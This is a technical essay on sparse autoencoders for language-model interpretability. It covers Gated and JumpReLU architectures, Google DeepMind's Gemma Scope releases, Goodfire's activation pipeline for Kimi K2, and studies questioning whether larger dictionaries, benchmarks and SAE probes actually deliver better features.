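The largest dictionaries were trained on activations from Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4, which are proprietary, so outside researchers could not experiment on those models. In the summer of 2024 Google DeepMind released hundreds of SAEs for Gemma 2, a family of language models that anyone can download. DeepMind's interpretability team had already redesigned the SAE encoder twice that year.

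### Gated SAEs

A ReLU encoder uses the same bias to choose which latents are active and to set their strength. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy et al., 2024) uses a hypothetical latent to show how these roles conflict. When its feature is present, the latent's value before ReLU averages 2, with a standard deviation of 0.5. When the feature is absent, interference from other features makes the value vary around 0 with a standard deviation of 1.

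Without a bias, this latent fires half the time when its feature is absent. A bias of −1 reduces that rate to 16%, and the latent still fires 98% of the time when the feature is present, but the average activation falls from 2 to about 1. Doubling every activation would restore the average but distort other values. A true value of 1.5 would become 1, and a value of 2.5 would become 3.

The Gated SAE gives each job its own bias:

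$$u_{\text{gate}} = W_{\text{gate}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{gate}}, \qquad u_{\text{mag}} = W_{\text{mag}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{mag}}$$

$$z = \mathbb{1}[u_{\text{gate}} > 0] \odot \mathrm{ReLU}(u_{\text{mag}})$$

The first factor is 1 for latents that the gate switches on and 0 for the rest, and the second sets the strength. In the example, the gate can switch on at 1 while the strength stays at its original value of about 2. The two matrices share their directions and differ only in a scaling factor for each latent, so the design adds just two numbers per latent.

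The gate is a step, which has no slope, so the reconstruction error can't train it. Rajamanoharan and colleagues therefore train it through two extra terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda\lVert \mathrm{ReLU}(u_{\text{gate}})\rVert_1 + \lVert x-\hat{x}_{\text{frozen}}(\mathrm{ReLU}(u_{\text{gate}}))\rVert_2^2$$

The L1 penalty applies only to the gate's values, so it no longer shrinks the latent activations. The last term keeps the penalty from pushing every gate value to zero, because it requires a copy of the decoder to rebuild the activation from the gate values alone. This term can't change the copy's weights, and results got worse when the team let it update the decoder.

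The extra reconstruction raises training compute by up to 50%, so the team gave the ordinary ReLU SAEs 50% more latents for a fair comparison. The table shows three SAEs from layer 20 of Gemma 7B, an earlier Google model whose normal loss is 2.54.

| SAE | Latents | L0 | Model's loss with the SAE | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 196,608 | 27.8 | 3.03 | 97.15% |
| Gated | 131,072 | 28.0 | 2.79 | 98.53% |
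| Gated | 131,072 | 12.3 | 3.03 | 97.14% |

At the same L0, the Gated SAE roughly halves the damage to the model's predictions, from 0.49 to 0.25, or it does the same damage with fewer than half as many active latents. The ReLU SAEs followed the October 2023 recipe, including resampling, and some of their training runs went badly. In one run at the same layer, only 3% of latents survived. The Gated SAE's lead might therefore have been smaller against Anthropic's April 2024 recipe.

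Fixing shrinkage explained only a little of the gain. The team took trained ReLU SAEs, froze their directions and learned only a new scale and offset for each latent. This removed the shrinkage but closed little of the gap, so the Gated SAEs must also have learned better directions. In a blind comparison of 342 latents, people rated the Gated ones slightly easier to interpret, by 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 2, but the difference was too small to rule out chance.

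### Passing a gradient through a threshold

Because the gate and the strength share their directions, a Gated encoder is equivalent to an ordinary encoder with a threshold for each latent. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, train that threshold directly. Writing $u$ for the value before the activation function and $\theta$ for the threshold:

$$\mathrm{JumpReLU}_\theta(u) = \begin{cases} u & \text{if } u > \theta \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad\quad \mathcal{L} = \lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda\lVert z\rVert_0$$

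The penalty now counts the active latents directly instead of using the L1 substitute. On a single token the loss gives the threshold no slope to follow, because a tiny change to $\theta$ nearly always leaves it exactly as it was. But over a large number of tokens, a slightly higher threshold switches the latent off on a few of them, so the *average* loss changes smoothly. Rajamanoharan and colleagues worked out its slope:

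$$\frac{\partial\,\mathbb{E}[\mathcal{L}]}{\partial \theta_i} = \big(\mathbb{E}[I_i \mid u_i = \theta_i] - \lambda\big)\,p_i(\theta_i), \qquad I_i = 2\theta_i\, d_i\cdot(x-\hat{x})$$

$I_i$ is the reduction in squared error from keeping latent $i$ on when its value is right at the threshold, and $\lambda$ is the price of keeping it on. The density $p_i(\theta_i)$ measures how common such borderline tokens are. To estimate the slope from a batch of $N$ tokens, the method uses those whose value lies within a narrow window of width $\varepsilon$ around the threshold:

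$$\frac{1}{N\varepsilon}\sum_{|u_i-\theta_i|<\varepsilon/2}(I_i-\lambda)$$

Suppose $\theta$ = 1, $\varepsilon$ = 0.2 and $\lambda$ = 0.5, and the latent has values between 0.9 and 1.1 on 10 tokens in a batch of 1,000. If keeping the latent on reduces the squared error on those tokens by an average of 0.3, the estimated slope is 10 × (0.3 − 0.5) / (1,000 × 0.2) = −0.01. A higher threshold would lower the loss, so training raises it. The threshold settles where a borderline activation reduces the squared error by exactly $\lambda$ on average. $\lambda$ therefore has a clearer meaning than in an L1 SAE, because it is the squared error that one more active latent has to remove to offset its sparsity penalty.

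A window that is too narrow contains few tokens and gives a noisy estimate, while one that is too wide includes tokens that aren't borderline. The sparsity penalty affects only the thresholds, so the encoder and decoder weights train purely on reconstruction, as they do with TopK.

The SAE applies the real threshold when it computes its output, but training uses an invented slope inside the window. Researchers call this a straight-through estimator, a 2013 term for an older trick. The name JumpReLU comes from a 2019 paper on defending neural networks against attacks. The main contribution of the JumpReLU SAE work was to show that the invented slope, averaged over a batch, estimates a real one. JumpReLU is best seen as a training fix built from borrowed methods, though it has an unusually good explanation for why it works.

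### A mild improvement

Rajamanoharan and colleagues compared their new JumpReLU SAEs with Gated and TopK SAEs on three layers of Gemma 2 9B. Each SAE had 131,072 latents and was trained on 8 billion tokens. At equal L0, JumpReLU SAEs consistently harmed the model's predictions less than Gated SAEs did, and were at least as good as TopK SAEs and often slightly better. The team shows these results as curves and calls JumpReLU a "mild improvement".

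JumpReLU's practical advantages may have mattered as much. It doesn't require the chips that share a large dictionary to compare their latents, as TopK does, and its loss needs only one reconstruction. Few latents died, even without resampling, whereas about 40% died at one layer in Gated SAEs trained with the original loss.

The main drawback was a small group of latents that fired on more than 10% of tokens and tended to be hard to interpret. They made up less than 0.06% of the dictionary, or at most 78 latents, but 78 latents that each fire on a tenth of tokens would add about 8 to L0, a noticeable share when L0 is below 100. Five people judged 405 latents in total and found the three designs about equally interpretable.

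### How the fixes spread

Anthropic's January 2025 recipe, published six months after the JumpReLU paper, credits its techniques to Rajamanoharan and colleagues. Anthropic's team adopted the learned thresholds and the straight-through estimator but changed how training uses them. In its version the invented slope also reaches the encoder weights, so they too respond to the sparsity penalty. That penalty is different as well:

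$$\lambda \sum_i \tanh\big(4\, z_i \lVert d_i\rVert_2\big)$$

The tanh function rises from 0 and levels off at 1. With the recipe's starting values, a latent that barely clears its threshold adds about 0.99 to the penalty, and a much stronger one adds 1. The penalty is therefore close to a count of active latents at the start of training, like Google DeepMind's, but it still has a slope. Anthropic's team had not tested all of these choices separately, so it is hard to say whether the changes improved on the original.

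Google DeepMind adopted Anthropic's fixes even faster. Its JumpReLU experiments of July 2024 started each encoder as a copy of its decoder and raised the sparsity penalty gradually, as Anthropic had recommended in April. The team also tried Anthropic's new penalty in Gated SAEs and found that this removed the need for resampling. Both companies published their methods in enough detail to copy, and a change to a loss function takes only a few lines of code, so it is much easier to pass on than a storage system or a training cluster.

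### Gemma Scope

*Gemma Scope* supplied finished dictionaries so that the cost of training would no longer be an obstacle for most researchers. It covered every layer of the 2-billion and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2, with separate SAEs for the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream. It also covered three layers of the 27-billion version. The main release has more than 400 SAEs, or more than 2,000 counting the different sparsity levels, with over 30 million latents, many of which probably overlap.

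That total is close to the 33.6 million latents in Anthropic's largest Sonnet dictionary. Anthropic put all of its latents on one layer, while Google DeepMind spread its own across two whole models so that researchers could follow a computation from layer to layer. The widest Gemma Scope dictionaries have about a million latents, about as many as Anthropic's smallest.

The amount of compute was also similar. The team used over 20% of the compute used to train GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, so at six operations per parameter per token, 20% is about 6.3 × 10²² operations. The announcement of *Gemma Scope* also gives the compute as about 15% of that used to train Gemma 2 9B, which trained on 8 trillion tokens. That is about 6.5 × 10²² operations, close to the first figure. The rough estimate for the largest Sonnet dictionary was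 6.6 × 10²², although it depended on guesses about Sonnet's width and the amount of training data.

A single SAE was fairly quick to train. Eight of Google's TPU v3 chips could process a batch of 4,096 activations through a dictionary of 131,072 latents in 45 milliseconds, and at that speed 8 billion activations take about a day. The hard parts were repeating this at 126 places in the 9-billion-parameter model, with several sparsity levels at each, and supplying the data.

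The team saved about 20 pebibytes (22.5 petabytes) of activations. It calculated that keeping activations on disk for 10 to 100 days typically cost less than a tenth as much as regenerating them once. Saving them also let the team retrain any SAE with different settings. Jobs ran at different speeds and sometimes crashed, so each one recorded the batches it had processed, and the data servers could go back for any it had missed.

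The team shuffled activations only within groups of about a million, which saved effort on a step that had become a bottleneck at Anthropic. It guessed that a perfect shuffle would not have helped much, but did not test this systematically.

### Gemma Scope 2

In December 2025, Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2, the successor to Gemma Scope, for the five Gemma 3 models, which range from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Google DeepMind stored about 110 petabytes of data and trained over a trillion parameters to build it, according to the announcement, *Gemma Scope 2* (2025).

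*Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) lists the dictionaries for each model, which allows an estimate of the total number of latents. The five models have 188 layers in total, and the team trained SAEs at three places in every layer, in widths of about 16,000 and 262,000 latents. That makes 1,128 dictionaries with about 157 million latents, not counting different sparsity levels, extra widths at selected layers, or the versions for chat models.

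| | Gemma Scope | Gemma Scope 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered at every layer | 2 | 5 |
| Largest model covered at every layer | 9 billion parameters | 27 billion parameters |
| Latents | Over 30 million | About 157 million (calculated, base models only) |
| SAE parameters | Hundreds of billions | Over 1 trillion, including related tools |
| Stored data | 22.5 petabytes | About 110 petabytes |
| Widest dictionary | About 1 million latents | About 1 million latents |

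The suite grew about fivefold in latents and stored data, but its widest dictionary stayed the same size. The team put its extra effort into covering more of each model and into dictionaries that span several layers.

These multi-layer dictionaries address the possibility that a model may spread one feature over several layers, a problem Anthropic's team left open in its work on Sonnet. In a cross-layer transcoder, each latent reads the input to one MLP layer and helps predict the output of that layer and all later ones. The number of decoder matrices therefore grows roughly with the square of the number of layers. A 26-layer model needs 26 + 25 + … + 1 = 351 of them, compared with 26 for separate transcoders. McDougall and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders only for the two smallest models. They trained crosscoders, which reconstruct activations at several layers at once, for all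 five models, but limited them to four layers.

They used a version of the sparse kernels that Leo Gao had written for OpenAI's SAEs, which reduced the amount of computation so that it grew roughly in proportion to the number of layers. They split the decoders across many chips to fit the weights in memory. To save training time, they assembled each multi-layer dictionary from single-layer ones they had already trained. Starting at the earliest layer, they selected latents and excluded the most similar latent in each later layer to avoid collecting the same concept repeatedly.

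The new release also fixed JumpReLU's main drawback, which was that some latents fired too often. JumpReLU training can estimate a gradient for how often each latent fires, so the team could add a penalty on the most frequent ones. A strong penalty eliminated every latent that fired on more than 10% of tokens. Another change let the team choose a target L0 before training, as TopK already allowed.

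Despite these refinements, McDougall and colleagues say they are "less excited about fundamental research into new SAE architectures" than about analysing large circuits and using SAEs on practical problems. Other groups can now do this work without training their own SAEs. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026), for example, describes the suite as background to its study of how further training changes a model.

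### Collecting activations from Kimi K2 Thinking

Goodfire, an interpretability company, has since trained an SAE on Kimi K2 Thinking, a trillion-parameter open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. The details come from Goodfire's own account, *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale*, which is also partly a recruitment notice.

The hard part was running the model fast enough. At 100 tokens per second, which Goodfire gives as a naive speed, processing 3 billion tokens would take almost a year. Goodfire modified SGLang, an open-source inference server, which is the kind of software companies use to run large models much faster for customers. SGLang keeps the GPUs busy by joining unrelated texts into one batch and cutting long texts into chunks, which makes it difficult to tell which token an activation came from. Copying activations out of the GPU in the obvious way would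 also stall the model.

Goodfire's engineers moved the copying into the background:

1. The GPU copies the activations to a reserved area of its own memory, and the model carries on with the next batch.
2. A separate process waits for that copy to finish and moves it to the computer's main memory.
3. Another process sorts the activations back into their original texts, labels each with its position, compresses them and writes them to disk.

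They also simplified the task by having the model only read existing text, which is much faster than generating text because the model can process many tokens at once. Each copy of the model occupied eight GPUs, and the engineers read the residual stream just after the GPUs had combined their partial results, so they did not have to assemble the vectors themselves.

The system processed 14,000 tokens per second on each group of eight GPUs. Ten groups finished the 3 billion tokens in six hours, compared with nearly a week for a simpler approach on the same hardware. Goodfire doesn't give a price, but at an assumed $3 per GPU-hour, the run's 480 GPU-hours would cost about $1,400, excluding storage, engineers' time and SAE training.

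The activations took up 33 terabytes after compression, or about 11 kilobytes per token. Gemma 2 9B's took about 14 kilobytes per token, uncompressed and at higher numerical precision. Kimi K2 Thinking has more than a hundred times as many parameters, but the size of one layer's activations depends on the width of the residual stream, which grows much more slowly than the parameter count. Storage was therefore a smaller problem for Goodfire than for Google DeepMind, especially since Goodfire saved only one layer.

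Goodfire's post describes the SAE training in one sentence and mentions no trouble with dead latents, sharding or shuffling. This suggests that training an SAE had become routine, at least at this size. The evidence is weak, because the post is about collecting activations and the training run was fairly small. OpenAI had trained its GPT-4 dictionary on 40 billion tokens, more than 13 times as many as Goodfire used.

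Goodfire reports that it could steer the model's written reasoning by turning latents up or down while the model was running. It does not report the number of latents, the reconstruction error or the share of dead latents, so outsiders have little basis for judging how good the dictionary is. The post does show that a small company can collect the data for an SAE on a trillion-parameter model overnight.

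## Whether larger dictionaries were better dictionaries

Engineering deserves much of the credit for lowering reconstruction error at a given sparsity, because larger dictionaries and longer training lower that error predictably. It deserves less credit for progress towards latents that match the model's features or help someone do a task. In early 2024 Anthropic's researchers found a case where one kind of progress occurred without the other.

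### A better trade-off with worse latents

In February 2024 Anthropic reported on a replacement for the L1 penalty that was meant to reduce shrinkage. For a latent with activation $z$, the penalty was:

$$\frac{A}{B}\tanh(Bz)$$

The penalty's slope is $A$ near zero, so it pushes weak activations towards zero just as an L1 penalty would. The slope falls to 7% of $A$ at $z = 2/B$, so the penalty hardly shrinks strong activations.

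SAEs with this penalty recovered more of the language model's loss at the same L0, often by a wide margin, but their latents were much harder to interpret. The team traced the problem to latents that fired too often, some on more than 10% of tokens. Adjusting $A$, $B$ and the architecture did not remove them, so the team stopped pursuing the method.

By August Anthropic no longer saw the problem. The team's best guess was that its April recipe had fixed it, but they had not run the ablations to check. The February result shows that sparsity and recovered loss can improve while interpretability gets worse, but not that the tanh penalty always has this effect.

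The August notes also describe two new tests of interpretability. In the first, a language model writes two sentences that differ only in one concept, such as the placebo effect. Claude then sees the text that most strongly activates a latent and guesses which of the two sentences activated it. In the second, Claude sees examples for two latents and decides which of them a new passage would activate. The team considered many versions of these tests and kept those whose scores improved when an ordinary SAE's loss fell, through either more latents or more training. That was a reasonable way to filter out noise, but it makes the tests unsuitable for checking whether a lower loss gives better latents, because the team assumed that it does when choosing them.

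On these tests, the newer SAE designs beat the ordinary L1 design but performed too similarly to rank against each other. Anthropic's team suggested choosing between them on other grounds, such as ease of use and how reliably they scale.

### Dictionaries for random transformers

A transformer with random weights has learned nothing, so a good measure of SAE quality should give its dictionary a low score. Bricken and colleagues ran this control in 2023 by shuffling the entries of each weight matrix in their one-layer model. Many of the resulting latents fired on a single token, such as "span" or "file". Others fired on seemingly arbitrary parts of LaTeX or computer code, and the team could not interpret them. They concluded that training gives a model's activations more structure than the text alone would. The automated scores did not show this clearly, since the shuffled model had the higher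 median because many of its latents were easy to explain.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, repeated the comparison on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They describe the 2023 scores differently, as separating the trained and random models effectively. Their own experiment used TopK SAEs with 64 times as many latents as dimensions and 32 latents active per token. They trained these on five versions of each model:

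| Version | What the researchers changed |
|---|---|
| Trained | Nothing |
| Randomised | Replaced every weight with noise of the same average and spread |
| Randomised except embeddings | Kept the trained vectors for tokens and replaced the other weights |
| Untrained | Used the weights from before training began |
| Control | Kept the trained weights but gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared |

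For each SAE, they sampled 100 latents and had a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 explain them. They then gave the same model passages with certain tokens marked and had it judge from the explanation whether the marks were in the right places. The control scored close to chance. The trained and random versions scored far closer to each other than to the control, and their reconstruction measures were often similar too. In the smallest model, the random versions scored noticeably lower than the trained one, but the gap narrowed as the models grew.

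A random network can give interpretable latents because text is already sparse. If an activation is $x = Dz$, where $D$ holds the feature directions and $z$ is a sparse list of strengths, then multiplying by a random matrix $W$ gives:

$$Wx = (WD)z$$

An SAE can still find the changed directions because their sparse strengths are the same. In toy experiments, random networks with ReLU seemed to make their inputs even sparser.

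The variety of tokens that activated each latent did distinguish the trained models from the random ones. In the trained models, deeper latents responded to a wider range of tokens, as abstract features should. In the random ones, most latents fired on one or a few tokens at every depth. For example, one latent in layer 24 of a randomised Pythia-6.9B fired on the word "tasks".

Heap and colleagues conclude that high average scores don't prove that an SAE has found anything the model learned, though they don't conclude that SAEs fail to do so. Their results also give a reason to distrust the scores as a way to compare dictionaries of different sizes. On Pythia-1B, SAEs with only twice as many latents as dimensions and four active latents per token reconstructed the activations much worse than the standard SAEs, yet their automated scores were similar.

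### Random directions in the dictionary

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained language model and randomised part of the SAE instead. They worked mainly with Gemma 2 2B and dictionaries of 73,728 latents. One baseline froze the decoder at its random starting directions, and another froze the encoder. A third let the decoder directions move but kept their cosine similarity to their starting points at 0.8 or more.

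| Measure | Partly random SAEs | Fully trained SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance explained | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Classifying text with a few latents | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Editing facts through latents | 0.73 | 0.72 |

These differences are small for a comparison between learned and partly random dictionaries. But the third baseline is less random than it sounds. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a cosine of 0.6 with any direction perpendicular to that starting point, so training can change it substantially. The baseline's encoder was also trained without constraint. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that the usual measures are insensitive to the exact directions in a dictionary, but weaker evidence that fully trained SAEs have learned little.

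Korznikov and colleagues also tested whether SAEs could recover known features from artificial data, which had 3,200 features in 100 dimensions with about 20 active at a time. They gave each SAE 3,200 latents and the right L0, and counted a feature as found if some latent had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it. When all features were equally common, TopK found 99.9% of them, while BatchTopK found only 3 features despite explaining about 67% of the variance. When some features were much rarer than others, TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka (a design with nested dictionaries) each explained about 71% of the variance. TopK found 43% of the features, and the other three found 7–9%, nearly all of them the most common ones.

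The test has unusually many active features, one for every five dimensions, so these percentages probably don't apply to language models. TopK's near-perfect result on equally common features still shows that the activations contained enough information to recover the directions, and that the other designs reconstructed the activations well without using those directions.

### Size in SAEBench

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues made the broadest controlled comparison in *SAEBench* (2025). They trained over 200 SAEs on Gemma 2 2B and Pythia-160M, using seven designs and dictionaries of about 4,000, 16,000 or 65,000 latents, and scored them on eight measures. The table shows how the scores on Gemma changed from the smallest size to the largest.

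| Measure | Most designs | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Loss recovered | Better | Better |
| Automated interpretability | Better | Better |
| Feature absorption | Worse | Slightly worse |
| Spurious correlation removal | Worse | Generally better |

Feature absorption happens when one feature implies another. Every pig is a mammal, so an SAE with a latent for each should activate both on text about pigs. If the two directions are perpendicular and both features have strength 1, the L1 penalty is proportional to 2. The SAE can instead learn a pig latent that points along the sum of the two directions and leave the mammal latent off for pigs. The reconstruction is the same, but L0 falls from 2 to 1 and the penalty from 2 to $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$. The mammal latent now fires on every mammal except pigs, so its label is misleading. A larger dictionary has room for more specific latents like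 the pig one, so it has more opportunities for absorption.

Matryoshka SAEs counter this by training several nested dictionaries at once. If $\hat{x}_m$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ latents alone, the main loss is:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \lVert x - \hat{x}_m \rVert_2^2$$

The set $\mathcal{M}$ might contain 1,000, 4,000 and 16,000. The first 1,000 latents must then reconstruct the input without the more specific ones, so a general latent for mammals has to fire on pigs as well.

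At the usual sparsity, Matryoshka SAEs did best on five of the eight measures, although they reconstruct activations slightly worse than TopK and BatchTopK SAEs of the same size and sparsity. A team that kept only changes that lowered the loss, as Anthropic's mostly did in April 2024, would have rejected the design. Their advantage on these measures did not appear on Pythia-160M, perhaps because such a small model represents the tested concepts poorly.

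The comparison can't show whether millions of latents are worthwhile. It tests common concepts such as professions and first letters, whereas the extra latents in Claude 3 Sonnet's larger dictionaries mainly added rarer ones. Most measures also reached most of their final value within 50 million training tokens, far too few to learn rare concepts. And dictionaries of all sizes were trained on the same amount of data, which may have disadvantaged the largest.

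### Noise in the measures

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audited six measures from the benchmark, which Chanin had helped build. Spurious correlation removal (SCR) did badly. SCR takes a classifier that has learned to mix up two attributes, such as profession and gender, switches off the latents most associated with gender, and measures how much of the bias disappears.

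Chanin trained 35 SAEs on artificial data with known features and added a perfect dictionary. When the spurious correlation removal (SCR) test switched off 10 latents, the perfect dictionary ranked below 11 of the trained ones. The rank correlation between SCR score and true quality was 0.65 with 10 latents switched off, −0.31 with 50 and −0.64 with 500. Karvonen and colleagues mainly reported results with 20 latents switched off, so the lower SCR scores they found for larger dictionaries are weak evidence that those dictionaries are worse. Their absorption result doesn't have this problem, but Chanin left absorption out of the audit because it measures one specific failure.

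A related measure, targeted probe perturbation, got worse as SAEs trained for longer and was also very noisy. When Chanin scored one Gemma Scope SAE five times with different random seeds, switching off 50 latents each time, the average score was 0.094 and the standard deviation was 0.021. Two SAEs would have to differ by 0.083, almost as large as the average score, before a single comparison between them could be trusted.

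Small changes to a design were even harder to judge. Chanin trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE three times each, and only 7 of 34 metrics differed reliably between the variants. Four of these seven measured reconstruction. On several of the other 27, the best variant changed from one set of training runs to the next. Small improvements were easiest to detect in reconstruction, which helps explain why researchers kept optimising it even though they knew its limits.

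The most reliable alternative was a version of sparse probing, which tests how well a few latents can classify text. This version used 113 datasets, compared with 5 in the original, but it still did not reliably distinguish variants of the same design.

### Recovering known features

*SynthSAEBench*, by Chanin and Adrià Garriga-Alonso, avoids some of this noise by using artificial activations. Its standard version has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with about 34 active at a time. Some features are much rarer than others, some tend to occur together, and about two-thirds belong to hierarchies in which a feature appears only when its more general parent does. The SAEs have only 4,096 latents, because language models probably also have more features than their SAEs have latents.

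To score an SAE, the benchmark matches each latent to a true feature and calculates F1, which combines the share of the latent's activations that occur when the feature is present with the share of the feature's appearances on which the latent activates. A perfect latent scores 1. Matryoshka SAEs did best, at about 0.88, despite poor reconstruction. Classifiers trained on the true labels for the 4,096 most common features averaged 0.974, so the input activations contained most of the information that the SAEs missed. No value of L0 solved the problem, because raising L0 detected more of each feature's appearances but also caused more false alarms.

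JumpReLU and BatchTopK performed nearly equally at the best sparsity levels. Much of the work on activation functions therefore seems to have produced several designs that perform similarly, while changing the training objective improved recovery more.

The clearest mismatch between reconstruction and recovery came from Matching Pursuit SAEs. These choose one latent, subtract its contribution from the activation, and choose the next from what remains. This more careful search gave the best reconstructions but poor recovery. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso packed the features into fewer dimensions, Matching Pursuit explained a larger share of the variance but its recovery fell, because the search used accidental overlaps between directions. This is a second reason to use a weak encoder, besides the one Bricken and colleagues gave.

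An SAE may do badly on a language model because the model's features are not directions. That cannot explain the mistakes every SAE design made on the benchmark, because the features in its artificial data are directions by construction.

### Probing and steering

In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether SAEs could beat simpler methods at a useful task, detecting harmful requests to a chat model. The training data combined harmful and harmless prompts, some with jailbreaks, which are additions meant to get around a model's refusals. The main test used new datasets and unfamiliar jailbreaks, and it included harmless prompts that looked harmful, such as a request to repeat a dangerous question in capital letters.

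The baseline was a linear probe, a classifier that learns one weight for each number in the activation. The team expected SAEs to do better on the unfamiliar test because a classifier restricted to a few meaningful latents should be less likely to learn accidental patterns.

| Classifier | Training data | Unfamiliar test |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on the activations | Nearly perfect | Nearly perfect |
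| One SAE latent | Could not fit it | Much worse |
| About 20 SAE latents | Fitted it | Distinctly worse |

Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap. Linear probes also did worse on the SAE's reconstructions than on the original activations, so the SAE had lost some relevant information. This suggests a problem with the dictionary itself, in addition to the use of few latents. These results don't show whether the model has a single feature for harmful intent, since the probe may combine many features.

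Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found the same pattern across many datasets. On average, SAE-based probes did worse than logistic regression on the activations when data was scarce, labels were unreliable or the test data differed from the training data. SAEs sometimes won on a single dataset, so the team tried combining them with other methods, but found no combination that consistently beat one made only of the simpler methods.

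The main comparison of steering methods is AxBench, a benchmark that Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues published in 2025. Chanin reports that they found steering with SAE latents worked worse than prompting the model or adding the difference between its average activations on two sets of text. Templeton and colleagues found the opposite on Claude 3 Sonnet, but in cases they had chosen because latents worked in them.

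Smith and colleagues decided to give basic SAE research a lower priority. They were worried that SAEs had not produced clear successes as easily as a major advance in interpretability should have. They wrote that no single negative result had persuaded them, and speculated that the field had invested too much in SAEs.

### Finding concepts without labels

Defenders of SAEs mainly reply that these tests favour probes. A linear probe needs labelled examples, so a researcher must already know which concept to look for. An SAE finds candidate concepts without labels, which is more useful when the researcher doesn't know what is wrong. Smith and colleagues accepted much of this argument and still expected SAEs to help with investigating unexplained failures, auditing models and suggesting hypotheses about text.

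In their own project, for example, SAE latents revealed that the harmful and harmless prompts differed in irrelevant formatting, such as whether they ended in brackets, and the team corrected the data before running the final comparison. Without that correction, the linear probes, which outperformed the SAEs, might have learned the formatting. The team thought it could probably have found the problem without SAEs, given more time. Kantamneni and colleagues likewise found that simple methods matched SAEs at detecting accidental patterns and low-quality datasets.

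Earlier work had more encouraging results. Kantamneni and colleagues cite studies in which SAEs helped remove bias from a classifier and find undesirable features in a preference model, which predicts which responses people will prefer. But each study examined a single example in detail, and some had stronger baselines than others. In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, a post about the project, the researchers say that pursuing more ambitious SAEs is still reasonable, but that this is different from thinking current ones are great.

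A very large dictionary also makes the most sense for exploration, because someone searching for an unexpected concept benefits if the dictionary covers more rare ones. A detector for harmful requests needs one good direction, so millions of extra latents do little for it. Nobody has yet measured the benefit for exploration well, because a benchmark needs a list of concepts in advance.

### Tracing circuits

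A single probe also can't trace circuits, which means following a computation from layer to layer. Tracing requires a set of units at every layer, which a dictionary supplies. Researchers then build an attribution graph, which estimates how much each active latent affects latents in later layers. Neurons can also serve as the units, and sometimes work about as well as latents.

*Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (Li, 2026) tested how well these graphs predict the effect of switching off one latent. In five pairs of TopK SAEs for Pythia models, switching off a latent changed which latents were active in the next layer in 74–89% of cases, but the usual graph treats the set of active latents as fixed. For one pair on Pythia-70M, its median error was 0.739, where predicting no change scores 1. Redoing the TopK selection after the predicted change reduced the error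 to 0.121.

The choice of activation function made a large difference. On another version of Pythia-70M, the usual graph had an error of 0.794 with TopK SAEs but only 0.075 with ReLU SAEs of the same size, even though the TopK SAEs reconstructed the activations better, leaving 13–16% of the variance unexplained compared with 17–22%. A ReLU latent's activation rises gradually from zero, whereas a TopK latent's jumps to a substantial value as soon as it ranks high enough. The two sets of SAEs were also trained differently, but the comparison suggests that improving reconstruction can make circuits harder to trace.

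Predicting the latents more accurately did not help predict the language model's behavior. When Li used the predictions to estimate changes in the model's preference between singular and plural verbs, the average error was 0.285 with the corrected graph and 0.146 with the usual one. Simply predicting no change gave an error of 0.237. Much of the switching between latents seems to come from the TopK rule, since changes in the SAE's reconstruction error largely cancel its effect inside the model.

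### Agreement between training runs

If a dictionary lists the model's real features, two SAEs trained on the same data should learn much the same latents. According to Chanin, a 2025 study by Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose found that two runs with different random seeds shared only about 30% of their latents. Bricken and colleagues reported closer agreement in 2023, but they measured how similarly latents fired, and they used a one-layer model.

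Li studied how this disagreement affects attribution graphs by training SAEs on two neighbouring layers of Pythia-70M in eight runs. Each SAE had 16,384 latents, with 32 active per token. Six runs started from different random weights, and the other two shared their starting weights but saw the data in different orders.

Li tried to rebuild one run's graph from another's. Matching each latent to at most one latent in the other run recovered only 22% of the graph, measured by the squared size of its entries. Matching each latent to a combination of a few latents recovered 57%. Only 20% of the decoder directions matched a single direction in the other run. Different runs therefore captured much of the same information but divided it into different latents. If so, the number of latents in a dictionary is a poor guide to the number of features in the model.

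Agreement was better for the latents that were active in the first run. Combinations of the second run's latents captured 85% of that part of the graph. But researchers normally keep only the active latents in each run, and with that restriction the figure fell to 47%. Changing only the order of the data caused a similar drop.

Most of the missing part came from latents that ranked just below the top 32. Adding back the 10% of inactive latents closest to the cutoff recovered 73% of the loss between runs with different seeds, compared with 11% for a random 10%. A latent that ranks 32nd in one run may have counterparts just below the cutoff in another, so two circuits can look quite different even when their dictionaries contain similar information.

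## Engineering or science: what researchers named as the main obstacle

When Anthropic announced its results on the one-layer model in October 2023, it wrote that, for the first time, it felt the next main obstacle to interpreting large language models was "engineering rather than science". Its method worked on a small model, and the next challenge was to apply it to models many times larger.

Chris Olah, who leads Anthropic's interpretability research, distinguished two kinds of scaling at the time. The first was whether SAEs would work on large models, and the second was whether researchers could combine a great many small findings into an account of a whole model that answers questions people care about. Engineering might be enough to solve the first, but it's much less clear that it would solve the second.

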